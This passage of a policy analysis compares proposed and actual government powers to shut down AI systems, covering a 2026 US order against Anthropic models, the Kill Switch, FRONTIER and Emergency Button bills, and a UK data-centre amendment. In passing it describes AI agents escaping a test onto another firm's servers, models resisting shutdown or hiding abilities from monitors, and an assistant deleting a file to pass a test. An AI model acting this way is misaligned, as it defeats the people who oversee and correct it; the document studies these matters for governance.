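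The courts have since divided over the February measures. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations, ruling that it violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and administrative law. The judge called the government's supporting record "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation under a different statute, according to the Congressional Research Service. None of this proves that Commerce acted for political reasons in June, since a different department sent the June letter and Amazon's report was real. But outsiders can't easily tell a security decision from a reprisal when an official gives no reasons.

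The best defence of such broad discretion is speed. Someone who discovers a serious jailbreak can share it in minutes, while a public regulation takes months. Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence decision does, and he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". Speed is a good reason to let one official act alone on the first evening, but it does not explain the lack of public reasons over the next 18 days. The FAA gave reasons even for its emergency grounding of the 737 MAX. An AI law could let an official act first and require written reasons within days, with any dangerous technical details going only to a judge.

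### The six questions

It was clear enough who gave the June order, since Lutnick signed the letter and Anthropic could confirm where it came from. The shutdown method also worked, because both models were closed. That was partly luck, since the order relied on a control that Anthropic happened to have.

The order was less clear about what had to stop. The letter named the two models but described the forbidden users in terms the company could not apply. The trigger was defined even less clearly. The regulation refers to an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence, but Lutnick did not say what made the risk unacceptable, and there was no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps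 with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

The order received almost no review. Lutnick offered no hearing, and the one known lawsuit against the order came from a customer. Kessler did not answer questions in Congress until July, after the models were back online.

Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but Anthropic got its models back through negotiation. In return, it committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. This took far less time than the 737 MAX's return to service, but the detailed terms remain undisclosed. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter lifting the controls sets no criteria for reimposing them and provides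 for no notice, hearing or appeal. Customers such as Legion are not party to the agreement, and it doesn't require anyone to warn them before the models go offline again.

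## The AI Kill Switch Act and two rival American bills

Three bills proposed in Congress in 2026 deal directly with shutting down AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or stop a system. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power as part of a much larger oversight scheme. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism but let them decide when to use it. None had become law by early December 2026.

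| Bill | Who could order a stop | What they could stop | Finding required | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Systems that the largest companies offer to others | A listed incident has occurred | No clause overriding them |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Secretary of Commerce | Development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model | An imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides new state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
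| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer alone | Advanced models sold in the United States | None; the developer decides | No provision reported |

All three bills draw on S.B. 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The FRONTIER Act uses the same number of operations as its threshold, and the Kill Switch Act uses the same dollar amount. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to have the means for a full shutdown before they began training such a model. The bill gave no official an emergency power to order a shutdown, so California's attorney general would have had to go to court.

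### Which companies the Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models. It presented the bill as a response to that shutdown and to the Hugging Face attack.

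The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. It also covers companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others through an online service or a programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

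These tests spare small businesses, but they measure size better than danger. A new company with a very capable model and no sales last year would not be covered. An established developer could also argue that a model it released this spring earned nothing in the previous year, because the bill is unclear about whether the $500 million must come from that one system or from all the company's large systems combined. The cost test also depends on cloud prices. If they halve, a model that was just over the threshold would fall below it without becoming any safer.

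The secretary could fix some of this. The bill requires the secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account what the systems can do and how companies make their weights available. This gives the secretary considerable discretion over who the law covers.

### What a company would have to be able to do

Within the same 90 days, the secretary would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to stop inference, end user access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Officials who knew about these controls in advance could avoid another order like the one in June, which Anthropic could not apply user by user.

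Every item on the list concerns a system that is already running. The bill doesn't mention training runs, so a company ordered to take a model offline could keep training its successor.

The secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system's answers, limiting its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. That last option could matter more to a hospital or a power company than anything else in the bill, since a sudden stop could itself do harm. But the secretary only has to consider these measures, and the final rules could leave them out. The timetable is also awkward, because the department would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down but only 90 days to make the ability to do so compulsory.

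### The trigger

Before issuing an order, the secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security that deals with hacking, and would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither could veto the order. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

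- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

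Only one of the four categories requires actual harm, so the secretary would not have to wait for deaths before acting. The loss-of-control category is very broad. Its examples are serious, including a system that gains access to its own weights without permission, but the definition sets no minimum severity. A coding assistant that deletes a file to pass a test is arguably pursuing an unintended goal too. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which protects companies against a shutdown over something trivial but does not limit how many trivial incidents they would have to report.

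In another respect the trigger is too narrow, because the emergency power depends on an incident that has already happened. In a statement that Lieu's office published, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only where it describes the graduated measures that the rules might require.

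If a researcher proved that a model on sale could help someone attack the electricity grid, but nobody had yet used it that way, the secretary would have no clear power to act. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was similar because it concerned a demonstrated jailbreak, not an actual attack. So Lieu's office is probably wrong that the bill would have solved the problem Commerce faced in June.

Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. That is reasonable for a careful account of what went wrong, but much too long for a first warning. An emergency power would work better if companies had to send a short notice within hours and a full report later.

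### From the order to the appeal

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the running record of what the system did. It must also notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm to the secretary that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. This duty is one of the best parts of the bill, because officials would not have to rely on a company's word the way the Federal Trade Commission did.

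The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, the same period airlines had after the 737 MAX grounding. Customers have no right of appeal under the bill, although an order might put one of them out of business.

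The bill does not require the secretary to give the company written reasons. Congress receives a report on the secretary's determination and the actions ordered, but the bill sets no deadline for it. More seriously, an order has no expiry date, and the bill does not specify what the company must show to get its system back. The bill is hardly better on restart conditions than Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. If the secretary refused to lift an order after the company had fixed the fault, a court could review the original order but would have no statutory standard for judging the repair.

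### The fines

The secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue from its covered technology.

The top fine would be a far smaller burden for a leading developer. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. The figure is unaudited and came from unnamed sources, but if it is roughly right, OpenAI takes in about $190 million a day, and the top fine of $20 million would equal about two and a half hours of revenue. Any company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion takes in more than that fine each day. If a stopped model accounted for a large part of its sales, the company could lose less money by defying the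 order than by obeying it.

A company would be unwise to rely on that calculation. The secretary can refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for "appropriate relief", and a company that defied the court's injunction would face contempt proceedings. The threat of a court order probably deters companies more than the fine does, but a court order takes longer, and the first day matters most in an emergency. A penalty set as a share of revenue would deter large and small companies more evenly.

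A clause near the end of the bill could do more damage. Under it, a technical defect that leads to a violation does not count as one if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This may be fair for a late form or a faulty log, but the clause applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. A company whose shutdown control failed during an emergency could argue that it had not broken the law as long as it fixed the control within 30 days.

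### Would it have applied to the Hugging Face attack?

The bill may not cover a repeat of the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The attack began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

The secretary could reasonably argue that the exclusion for testing does not apply. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and an environment is not controlled once the agents have left it for another company's servers. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined, and that the agents were still working on the task they were given in the test. A court might accept either reading, but the secretary's is closer to the purpose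 of the exclusion, which is presumably to let companies provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory without having to report all of it.

The requirement that a company offer the system to others is harder to get around. Lieu's office says the model that escaped was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun supplying to approved customers in June. The secretary might therefore have had a case for stopping it. The case for stopping the prototype would have been much weaker, because OpenAI had not made it available to anyone.

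Timing would also have been a problem. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that it was responsible. If OpenAI had learned of its role only on 21 July, it could lawfully have waited until 5 August to tell Homeland Security.

Congress could fix the coverage problems with a few words. It could limit the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment and extend the bill to models used internally, which include developers' newest and least understood ones. Without those changes, the bill may miss the kind of accident that prompted it.

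### Kennedy's button

Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said on the Senate floor that his AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. The bill would therefore require shutdown capability without creating a shutdown authority.

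This avoids the danger of an official switching off a company for political reasons. It also lets the developer answer most of the six questions about a stopping power. A compulsory switch would not have helped in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI could already stop its agents but did not yet know they were responsible.

On 16 September Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate advance a bill quickly if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He argued that Congress should understand the technology better first, and that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected it because it would cause further delay. The New York Sun's *Rand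 Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy conceded his bill was imperfect but called it necessary.

One senator's objection is weak evidence of how the other 99 would have voted, but senators of both parties had told the Associated Press the day before that they did not expect AI legislation to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment".

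### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Most of the bill concerns published safety plans, audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Section 8 contains the shutdown authority.

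The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The power would cover any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of the company's revenue. It would therefore reach training runs, unreleased prototypes and new companies, all of which the Kill Switch Act could miss. An order could cover part of a model's use, certain categories of people, or any use without a specified safeguard.

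The secretary would need to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a biological or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

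Those numbers set a high bar. After the Hugging Face attack, the secretary would have had clear power over OpenAI's prototype, but would have needed evidence that its agents could do damage on that scale. The word "imminent" limits the secretary less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present even if the disaster might be years away. A secretary who wanted to act early could rely on that wording, and a court would have to decide whether Congress intended that reading.

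The bill is also relevant to the argument Anthropic made in June, that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". This exemption requires a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a company cannot exempt information merely by showing that other AI models also supply it.

In an emergency, the secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would have to receive notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too close to allow it. The order would have to identify the model, describe the danger, give the preliminary basis for the decision and state the criteria for lifting it. If a repair could remove the danger, the order would also have to describe the repair. Lutnick's letter named the models but included none of these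 other details.

A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must then decide within 30 days and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. To keep the restrictions, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The secretary must lift an order once the company meets its criteria or the imminent risk has passed, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. The secretary may not issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. A similar rule would have stopped Interior Secretary Salazar from replacing his blocked drilling moratorium with one that had the same scope and a better explanation.

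These provisions handle review and restart much better than the Kill Switch Act does, but they give the courts too small a role. No court may review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the Act, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. If the secretary withdraws a provisional order or lets it lapse, a judge may never consider its legality. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could have imposed its 18-day restrictions on Anthropic by provisional order and lifted them without having to defend them in court. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days, but the public might not have learned the reasons for it, because the duty to publish applies only to final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

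The secretary would get evidence by a better route than under the Kill Switch Act, because a developer would no longer be the only one able to report a danger from its own model. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would each have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by Commerce. If that organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary. The developer would still choose, and presumably pay, the organisation.

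Violating an order carries a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, half the top fine in the Kill Switch Act. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs others to do so, could also go to prison for up to ten years. The threat of prison might deter an executive even if the company could easily afford the fine.

### An end to improvised orders?

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Courts could not enforce a restriction that bypassed the section, and the developer could sue to block it. The clause looks like a direct response to the June letter.

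It might not have stopped that letter, because the ban depends on the government's reason for acting, and the export rules that Lutnick cited concern diversion to foreign military intelligence. Commerce could have said that it acted because of diversion and not catastrophic risk, and without written reasons that claim would have been hard to disprove. To prevent this, Congress would need to require written reasons for every federal order that takes a frontier model offline, whatever statute the government relies on.

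The clause would also cause problems if Congress passed both House bills. If Homeland Security issued an order under the Kill Switch Act restricting a model on the same ground, the FRONTIER Act would make that order unenforceable unless the Kill Switch Act expressly referred to section 8, which it does not do as introduced.

### What the states could still do

The Kill Switch Act has no clause overriding state law. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu accepts that federal rules could replace state ones once Congress sets a reasonable standard, but that he told Bloomberg Government he would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling.

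The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, and their laws protecting children. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends a uniform national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulation.

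The three subjects do not include the power to order a shutdown. As the bill is worded, California could apparently still pass a law allowing a state official to order a model offline within the state, because the clause on exclusive means binds only federal officials. A developer would certainly argue in court that a state order conflicted with the federal scheme. If the state won, a company that could not reliably tell Californians from other users might have to shut its model down everywhere, as Anthropic did in June.

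Trahan has since moved towards Lieu's position. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised bill that would override state laws weaker than the federal standard but keep more protective ones. A week later she had not released the bill's text, and it was unclear whether Obernolte would stay on as a sponsor.

### The limit set by open models

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, objects that a shutdown order cannot recall an open model. That is true of copies people have already downloaded. Neither House bill solves this problem, though each addresses a different part of it.

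The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that operate a large system and sell access to it, whether or not they trained it. A cloud company that earned $500 million a year from hosting someone else's open model would have to be able to shut that model down. The Act would not cover smaller hosts or private users. It might also not cover a developer that only published weights for download, since a download is not obviously a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".

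An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover the original model, modified versions of it, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A stranger who downloaded the weights a year before the order and runs them alone is not obviously in any of these groups, so the order could cover the stranger's copy without binding the stranger.

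The Kill Switch Act doesn't say whether a large company that both hosts a model and publishes its weights must be able to shut down copies that others have downloaded. It requires the ability to "shut down such technology", while California's S.B. 1047 limited its requirement to copies under the developer's control. The secretary could interpret the Act strictly, as a ban on releasing the weights of any covered model, or could add California's limit by rule and exempt downloaded copies. Congress should make that choice itself, since it would determine whether the largest American companies may publish their best models.

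The objection is strongest against the expectation that a shutdown order will remove a dangerous ability from the world. It is weak against an order to stop a closed model, or one to a large host whose customers account for much of an open model's use. Stopping such a host would reduce the harm even if private copies survived.

### The wider objections

Paul's complaint about medical software applies less to the Kill Switch Act than to Kennedy's bill, because the Act's revenue and cost tests exclude ordinary clinics and software firms. But a hospital whose prescription checker runs on a covered model would still lose the checker if the secretary stopped the model. The best answer to this is the provision for moving dependent services to a backup, which is a good reason to make that provision compulsory.

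Technology companies also argue that slowing American developers would only help Chinese ones, who would not stop, according to The Logic's *U.S. Congress members propose an AI kill switch*. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the Kill Switch Act, disagrees. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said in the statement from Lieu's office. He predicts that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will win customers their competitors cannot.

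If Beall is right about the customers, the market would already reward companies for building good controls, which weakens the case for compelling them. But the market would not give an official the power to order a stop when a company refuses, so that emergency power needs a different defence. The argument about China applies much better to a long halt on all development than to an order against one faulty system. An American company would lose sales if its model went offline for a few days for repairs, but this would hardly change which country leads. However, the Kill Switch Act permits orders with no expiry date, which could last much longer.

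Supporters such as Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, also argue that no current law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring that ability. Kennedy's bill would also require it, and the poll doesn't show that voters want a cabinet secretary to control its use. After the June dispute, some of them might reasonably hesitate to support that.

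### Where the bills stood in December 2026

In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027, and he told Bloomberg Government that this was possible, according to Broadband Breakfast. The House had referred the FRONTIER Act to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee, and Trahan's revision existed only in outline. Kennedy's bill had not advanced since Paul's objection. Bills lapse if Congress has not passed them by the end of the session, and their sponsors must then reintroduce them.

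The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for new versions. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House Democrats also chose Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. He is drafting a separate bill on AI testing, audits and disclosure.

A Senate majority of 56 is four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto whatever passed. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes him as hostile to anything that might hinder the industry. It says legislation is likely to be hard to pass, though some sceptical Republicans might help. The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)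 that both parties have shown interest in frontier-model rules, but that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

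## The British proposal for a power over data centres

In 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an emergency power to shut down data centres in Britain, or the AI systems running in them, regardless of who developed the models. The American bills place most of their duties on companies that develop or sell AI. Britain hosts many data centres but has few frontier developers, so it would struggle to enforce a similar law against the developers of most of the models its people use. The government opposes Sobel's proposal, and the House of Commons never voted on it.

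Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services from cyberattack. The bill would also put certain data centres under mandatory security standards for the first time, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, worked with Sobel on the text, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs sponsored the amendment, including seven from Labour and two Conservatives. On 2 June Sobel told the Commons that Britain had no power of its own to "pull the plug" during a dangerous AI cyberattack, as Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records.

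### The order and the emergency

The text appears in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of a data centre, or only of AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer system or network;
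- the use or operation of an AI system caused or contributed to this, whether or not the system acted autonomously;
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would not have to wait for deaths but, as under the Kill Switch Act, something must already have gone wrong.

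A definition later in the clause narrows the power much further by requiring that the AI system be available to a substantial number of people in Britain, or to providers of essential services. An attacker who downloaded an open model and ran it on rented British servers to attack the electricity grid would not have made that copy available to anyone. A minister could argue that the same model is available to the public elsewhere, but the data centre's operator might reasonably doubt that the order was lawful. The definition also seems to exclude an unreleased prototype like the one in the Hugging Face attack.

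### Equipment, drills and the High Court

The amendment would not create the power directly. Ministers "may" create it through regulations, so a government that disliked the power could leave the regulations unwritten. A minister facing an emergency would then have nothing to use. If ministers did write them, the regulations would have to cover four duties for data-centre operators:

- having the technical equipment needed to carry out an order;
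- keeping a secure communication channel for the minister;
- holding regular emergency exercises;
- completing a post-mortem before reopening.

The exercises may be the most useful part of the proposal. An operator that has practised will know which customers share a power circuit with the machines it has to stop, and how to tell a real order from a forged one.

Failing to meet these requirements would be an offence. The clause does not expressly make it an offence to disobey the shutdown order itself, though the regulations could. If a minister reasonably believed that an operator had committed the offence or might be about to, the regulations could let officials close the premises or turn off the systems. The operator would then receive written reasons and could apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or award compensation.

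This route to the court is available only after officials use those enforcement powers. An operator that obeyed the first order immediately would have to rely on judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging a minister's decision. The clause thus oddly offers a clearer remedy to an operator suspected of an offence than to one that cooperated. It gives the operator's customers no right to apply.

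Parliament would hear the reasons sooner than Congress would under the Kill Switch Act. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in each House. The clause makes no exception for secret intelligence, though a government would certainly want one. Elsewhere, the bill would give ministers a general power to issue directions to companies in the interests of national security. The government intends to lay copies of those directions before Parliament unless national security prevents it, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

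Before a data centre could reopen, its operator would have to report the incident and take measures to prevent another. The clause does not specify who would judge those measures, and an order would have no expiry date. If a minister stopped one AI system but left the data centre open, the clause would set no conditions for restarting it.

### The government's response

The Commons debated the bill on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three votes that day, all on other amendments, which were all defeated. The bill then passed to the House of Lords without a final vote. By early September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had proposed a similar power there. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he called it a "vital safety net".

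The Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, rejected the idea that month. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which a spokesperson said that blocking access to AI systems in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly said that switching off access would do little to protect Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

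Both are right about development abroad, and no British law could solve that problem alone. But they are talking about access to a model, while Sobel's clause would also stop the machines running it. If a model in a British data centre were attacking British hospitals, shutting down those machines would stop that copy of the model.

The government has since become more interested in learning about AI incidents. On 12 October it said it would explore strengthening the bill and how companies could report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, are also considering how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. A week later the government tabled an amendment intended to help it learn how AI security incidents occur, with detailed rules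 to follow, Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports.

Neither announcement appears to include a shutdown power. As of early December 2026, it appeared that the bill had not become law and that the Lords had not voted on Clement-Jones's proposal. If the bill passes without the proposal, ministers might try to use their general power to give national security directions, much as Lutnick used export law. But the operator might never have installed the necessary controls or practised using them.

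### What a stop at the data centre can do

An order to a developer works only if officials can find the developer and the developer is able and willing to obey. An order to a data centre doesn't depend on the developer, so it can stop a stolen copy, a modified open model, or a system whose developer is bankrupt or has lost control of it. It could also interrupt a training run, although Sobel's definition of an emergency would rarely allow this. The data centre's operator is usually a company with staff and property in the country, so a court can punish it for refusing.

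However, the operator may know very little about what it is shutting down. A cloud company owns its machines and can usually shut down the ones a particular customer is using. In many other data centres, the operator provides only space, power and cooling, and the tenants own the machines. Such an operator can cut the electricity to a rack or a hall but may not know which tenant is running the dangerous model. A tenant may also have rented its machines to someone else. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026) describes a duty in the bill for operators to give regulators basic details such as names and addresses. Officials planning a shutdown would also need an emergency contact for every large tenant and a map of which machines the operator can isolate.

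Size is an imperfect guide to which data centres matter. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, then the minister responsible, explained that the bill uses a capacity threshold and would partly cover smaller data centres if they supply essential services. A proposal by Baroness Kidron, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would include any data centre where an incident was likely to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. Both tests depend on who would suffer if the data centre failed, so an attacker could run a copy of a model in a small data centre that meets neither.

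A shutdown may seriously harm a data centre's other customers. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, told MPs that Amazon and Microsoft together hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, a figure she attributed to the competition regulator (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Closing one of those companies' data centres could disable hospitals, banks and government offices that have never used the model in question. Some could switch to another site, but only if they had arranged it beforehand.

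Large-scale disruption to essential services is one of the three harms that make a risk "catastrophic" under Sobel's clause. A careless order could itself cause this kind of emergency. The clause does not require the minister to try the narrower order first, weigh the harm to other customers or warn them. If the whole building were closed, the restart process could also prolong those customers' losses, because they might have to wait while an operator that only supplies the electricity tried to prove that a tenant's AI model would not misbehave again.

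### One model in two countries

Suppose an American company runs the same model in Slough, west of London, and in Virginia. Dozens of British hospitals use agents built on it to manage appointments and prescriptions. The agents then begin altering records and locking staff out.

The minister orders the Slough operator to stop the company's machines. The operator can do so within minutes, without waiting for engineers in California to agree. But online services often redirect traffic automatically when a site fails. If the company's software treats the shutdown as an ordinary fault, it will send the hospitals' requests to Virginia and the agents will keep running there. To end the service, the minister also needs the company's cooperation or a way to disconnect the hospitals.

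If the company had served Britain only from Virginia, the minister would have no British operator to order. The minister could ask Washington to act, or ask internet providers to block the service, though users could get around the block. A power to withdraw a model from the market, like the European Union's, would apply to the developer, but the minister would still depend on a foreign company to obey. The quickest remedy would be to tell the hospitals to revoke the agents' passwords, because hospitals are in Britain, control their own systems, and don't need to know where the model is running.

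### The minimum for a hosting country

A country in Britain's position therefore needs to be able to give orders both to the data centres on its territory and to the essential services that use AI from abroad. Sobel's clause covers only the data centres. The six questions would have roughly the following answers in the smallest design that covers both.

| Question | Minimum answer for a hosting country |
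|---|---|
| Who orders? | One named minister, with a deputy who can act at any hour |
| What must stop? | The smallest group of machines the operator can isolate, and the whole building only if that fails; or an essential service's connection to a foreign model |
| On what trigger? | A serious incident, or strong evidence that one is close, involving any AI system, public or private |
| By what means? | Tested controls at data centres, and a practised way for essential services to disconnect and keep working |
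| With what review? | Written reasons within days, and a prompt court hearing for operators and the customers they cut off |
| On what restart conditions? | Unaffected customers return first; the AI system returns once someone other than its developer has checked the repair |

Naming the minister matters because in British law "the Secretary of State" can mean any cabinet minister with that title. The bill has already moved between departments, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, and neither is the Cabinet Office. An operator that receives an order at night should not have to work out which department can send it.

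The trigger for using the power needs better evidence than a hosting country normally has, because the developer and its records are abroad. Another amendment before the Commons in June would have required the government's cyber incident team to pass technical information about AI-related incidents to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours. That would help investigators, but 72 hours is too long to wait for a first warning.

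The duty to keep working without a foreign model would be useful even if Britain never ordered a shutdown. Onwurah cited the American restrictions on Claude Fable 5 as evidence that a foreign government's decision could disrupt British services. A hospital with a tested backup is safer whether the British or the American government stops the model. Backups cost money, though, and the government has other priorities. Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the government in the Lords in November 2025, said the aim was to secure British access to the best models (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Developers might place their machines elsewhere if they feared arbitrary closures, which is another reason to publish the trigger and the restart conditions in advance.

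A hosting country depends most on others when a model is to be restarted. It can check that an operator has isolated the right machines, but only the developer can retrain a closed model, and the developer may refuse to let foreign officials examine the weights. In practice, the minister may have to choose between accepting tests by the developer's home government and keeping the model off British machines.

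Other countries may in turn depend on the host country to shut a system down. If a model running in Slough served only foreign customers and attacked hospitals in France, French officials would have no machine there to switch off. Sobel's clause would probably not let a British minister act either, because the system would not be available to the British public or to British essential services. Britain could stop such an attack if the clause dropped that requirement and covered victims abroad.

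## The European Union's power to restrict or withdraw a model

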